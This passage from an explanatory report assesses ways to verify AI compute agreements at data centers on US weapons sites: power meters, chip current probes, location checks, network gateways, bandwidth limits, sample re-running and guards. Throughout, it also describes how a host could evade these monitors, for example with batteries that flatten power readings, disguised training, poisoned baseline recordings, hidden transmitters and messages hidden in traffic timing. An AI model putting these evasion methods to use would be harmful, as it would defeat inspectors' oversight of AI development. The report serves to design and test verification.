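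The worst case for hidden work falls to 34 percent if inspectors can rerun the declared work, measure its energy use, and know how fast the host's chips were running, but no deployable method can determine that speed. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle equipment, the worst case falls to about 6 percent. If that figure held for a whole building with 700,000 chips, the hidden work could still equal that of about 41,000 chips. Nobody has worked out the worst case for many chips that share power and cooling.

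To monitor a data center on a nuclear site, inspectors would need the separate meter suggested earlier. If they saw only the total power used by the data center and the site's other plants, they couldn't distinguish a 50-megawatt change in the other plants' power use from the work of about 36,000 H100s.

A power meter may be better for detecting training than for measuring the amount of computing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, using just two power readings a second for five minutes, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm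 rate of 1 percent.

An operator can disguise the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each cycle. The most effective version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 percent of the runs. With the disguise, a small test model also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality. These results are promising, but the power readings were simulated, not measured at a working data center.

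Other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of each facility's normal signals, but they would need access to its equipment to make one. If the data center shared a supply with weapons plants, the list would have to cover those plants, and the NNSA would probably refuse to provide it.

Batteries could defeat the method by charging and discharging in step with the chips, so that the meter reading stays flat. NextEra has ordinary commercial reasons for the batteries it plans at the Paducah campus, but inspectors would still want their meter between the batteries and the chips.

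### A sensor beside each chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best working test of the past year, which used a sensor much closer to the computing: a current probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The probe recorded 23 hours of activity. Software learned what the declared work looked like, which was answering users and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

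This approach does not require inspectors to guess how a host might cheat. Kimpson reviews 2026 experiments in which two pairs of researchers, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari, used examples to teach software to recognize AI training. Both pairs reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against a disguise the software had not learned.

Results from one chip running a small model may not hold for a 1-gigawatt data center. If each of its 700,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 80,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting, and nobody has tested how well that works.

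The host could also sabotage the recordings of declared work that the software learns from. When Kimpson added 18 short periods of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software missed all of the best-hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to be present on several days while the recordings were made, and return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work.

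At Savannah River, the probes would be foreign equipment left on a weapons site for years. A probe clamped to one cable inside a commercial hall is unlikely to pick up anything about tritium, but American officials would want to take a few probes apart to make sure.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. Delays can make it appear farther away than it is, but never closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

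IAPS lists this method as novel but not invasive, and suggests that governments could use export controls to test it before they need it for an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that chip makers could build it into new chips or add a second processor beside existing ones. The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine to answer in the chip's place.

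A rough location is enough to show that a chip has not left the country, and it reveals nothing about guard posts or neighboring buildings, which makes the method attractive for a weapons site. But a circle 100 kilometers in radius around Savannah River includes the whole site, so inspectors could not tell whether a chip was on the leased tract or in a weapons building. The method would also fail in a classified hall with no connection to the public internet, because the chips there could not reply.

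Beijing would also find it hard to trust location reports from the chips. Under export controls, Washington would rely on American-designed chips to report their location in China, but at Savannah River, Beijing would have to rely on chips from an American company. It would suspect that the US government could get the chips' cryptographic keys. It would have the same suspicion about chips that kept secure logs of their work, although Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise results of any verification layer.

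### Fingerprints of network traffic

Network taps would let inspectors collect evidence without trusting the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data says.
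2. It sends only the hashes to the other government. A simple glass splitter in the fiber gives the host an identical copy, so the host can confirm that nothing else left.
3. The host stores the original traffic.
4. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure computer for checking.

If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of the misreported records, regardless of the total amount of traffic. The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in the address labels on each packet, so the gateway would change the timing and rewrite the labels.

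Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design depends on people monitoring the building, because a single untapped cable would defeat it. Amodo Design, which supplied the equipment for Kimpson's test, is studying whether simple splitters work at data center speeds.

A gateway at the outer boundary helps inspectors detect results leaving the data center, but it does not prevent secret computing inside. That detection may be enough at a commercial campus, since a company gains little from a model it can never send anywhere. But on a weapons site, government scientists might work next door, and if the boundary included their offices, they could use a secret model without sending anything through the gateway. The boundary would so have to enclose the chips and little else. Idaho's rule that tenants cannot use the laboratory's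 fiber would make this easier.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Limiting bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, would need less new equipment. The slow links described earlier would let a small group of chips answer users but not train efficiently with other groups. Scher and Thiergart calculate a possible limit from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on groups of 128 H100s.

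During training, each group works on different text and calculates a correction for every number in the model. At the end of each step, which took about 6.2 seconds, it sends out its corrections and receives the average from all the groups. Each correction takes up two bytes, so the traffic in each direction is:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

When the finished model answers users, only text has to enter and leave the group. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in its vocabulary. Meta's published speeds suggest that 128 chips could read about 40,000 tokens a second:

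40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. A developer could reduce this by letting each group train for 100 steps between exchanges and by compressing the corrections 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart assume that both methods work together, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would be enough to carry users' text but would make even this lower-bandwidth training about 100 times slower.

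They also considered splitting the model itself, so that each group handled a few layers and passed intermediate results to the next. Under the same limit, the groups could process about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if better methods made this 100 times faster, compared with 2.6 million tokens a second in Meta's training.

Under the limit, loading Llama into a group of chips would take 75 days. The proposed solution is a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would then load in about 16 seconds. A cheat could also use these full-speed periods to exchange corrections, but this would probably not help much. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups trained separately for up to 500 steps between exchanges. At Llama's pace, 500 steps would take less than an hour, and the groups would complete about 28,000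 in 48 hours.

Inspectors would look only at cables and switches, not at code, but they would have to make sure nobody had added another cable or a radio. Researchers have trained a small model over links of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, so a hidden transmitter could carry enough data for training. Scher and Thiergart therefore call for cameras, random visits, checks on the suppliers of network equipment and possibly a metal cage around each group of chips to block radio signals. A data center with 700,000 chips would have about 5,500 groups.

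This method would suit a weapons site better than most other methods. The cameras could point only at the racks, and the cages would make it harder for a foreign device to transmit anything about the surroundings. The host would probably refuse a live video link, but inspectors could review recordings during visits if they had sealed the cameras themselves.

The numbers come from a calculation based on a 2024 model, and Scher and Thiergart present the limit only as an illustration. They expect engineers could develop the equipment in less than two years. A limit this low might rule out services that generate images or video. It would also restrict training less if developers used most of their computing to generate training text, since that work resembles answering users. Scher and colleagues explain that the MIRI draft agreement includes limits on bandwidth and on the numerical precision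 of the chips' calculations among its options.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Slow links might help inspectors distinguish training from answering users, but they would not show whether the model answering users was a permitted one. Someone has to repeat part of the computation and compare the results to check that.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, proposes doing this in the shared data center described earlier. It rates rules on data center computing as impossible to verify today but possible to verify after five years of serious effort, even if agreements have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Its best practices nevertheless include the advice to "keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible".

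A company at Savannah River might agree to send samples of its work to a neutral data center, but the NNSA would almost certainly not send weapons calculations to one that China had helped to check, however secure it was.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, would keep the samples inside the inspected data center. The host, the other government and a third party would each supply a small cluster of computers, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. All three clusters would repeat the same piece of work, and no result could leave the room unless all three matched. If there was no problem, the other government would learn little more than which samples had passed. The draft calls for ordinary parts that engineers could install in weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware.

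Exact repetition is difficult because AI chips round their results as they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different answer. An operator could hide information in these differences. The draft's author has shown, for one small model, that software can reproduce the original result exactly if the operator records details such as the type of chip and how many requests it handled at once. The rest of the system is still only a design. Cryptographic proofs might one day make the shared room unnecessary, but proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a medium-sized model took an A100 more than 13 minutes.

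Checking on site would keep the host's secrets on its own land, but would also expose them to foreign computers. According to the draft, a host could tolerate practically no leaks to the other government, and every additional checking room adds a place where one could happen. The NNSA might accept such a room for a tenant's commercial work, but probably not for its own work.

### Guards who work for the host

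Most of these methods still require people to enter the building, if only to install a device and check that nobody has tampered with it.

| Method | Progress by late 2026 | Entry still needed | Main difficulty on a weapons site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | None | Small halls in existing buildings |
| Meter on the site's supply | Simulated for detecting training | To install and check the meter | Supplies shared with other plants |
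| Sensor beside the chip | Worked on one chip | For recordings and maintenance | Foreign devices in the building |
| Location reports | Proposed for export controls | None, if the keys are secure | Halls with no outside connection |
| Network gateway | Design on paper | To check every cable | Government offices inside the boundary |
| Slow links | Calculation | For cameras and random visits | Control of the recordings |
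| Re-running samples | Small parts demonstrated | To secure the checking room | Foreign computers near secret data |

This need for entry leads to the best argument for guarded sites. The low-trust draft requires a continuous record of who enters the data center and which devices they touch, monitoring of the cables and the outer perimeter, and random inspections of parts. A weapons site already has fences, badges and armed guards, while a developer in a suburb would have to pay for similar protection.

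Those guards could stop thieves and foreign agents from interfering with the equipment, and they might also catch a tenant cheating without the government's knowledge. But the draft assumes a harder case, in which the government and its companies cheat together. At Savannah River, the guards answer to the government the inspectors have come to check. They could let a technician in at night to move a cable and leave the visit out of the log. A closed site would make this easier to hide, because fewer outsiders would be there to notice.

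The draft suggests using guards from diverse backgrounds. At Savannah River, American guards could control the outer fence while a mixed team watched the doors of the data hall. The IAEA's inspections at the K-Area vault are an encouraging precedent for working inside an American perimeter. Seals would be less useful in a busy data hall than in the vault, however.

Employees may also notice things that sensors miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The tenant's uncleared workers at Savannah River would face fewer legal obstacles to speaking than workers in a classified hall.

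### What happens after an alarm

Even a good sensor cannot prove that a host has broken an agreement. An alarm from the current probe means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work, and the operator might have forgotten to declare a new program. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before drawing any conclusion.

The low-trust draft warns that the sensors will not deter cheating if a host can blame every alarm on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. It recommends that both governments test the equipment for common faults beforehand and agree on a series of steps, each requiring the host to disclose more.

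The last step could be a visit if the data center were in a suburb, but British and Norwegian researchers expected short-notice visits of this kind to be of little value at a weapons site. Sensors could therefore replace the easy routine visits and leave inspectors with only the difficult ones. One way to avoid this would be to send the technicians who already come every few months to maintain the sensors. The site would have cleared them in advance, and they would know what the hall normally looked like.
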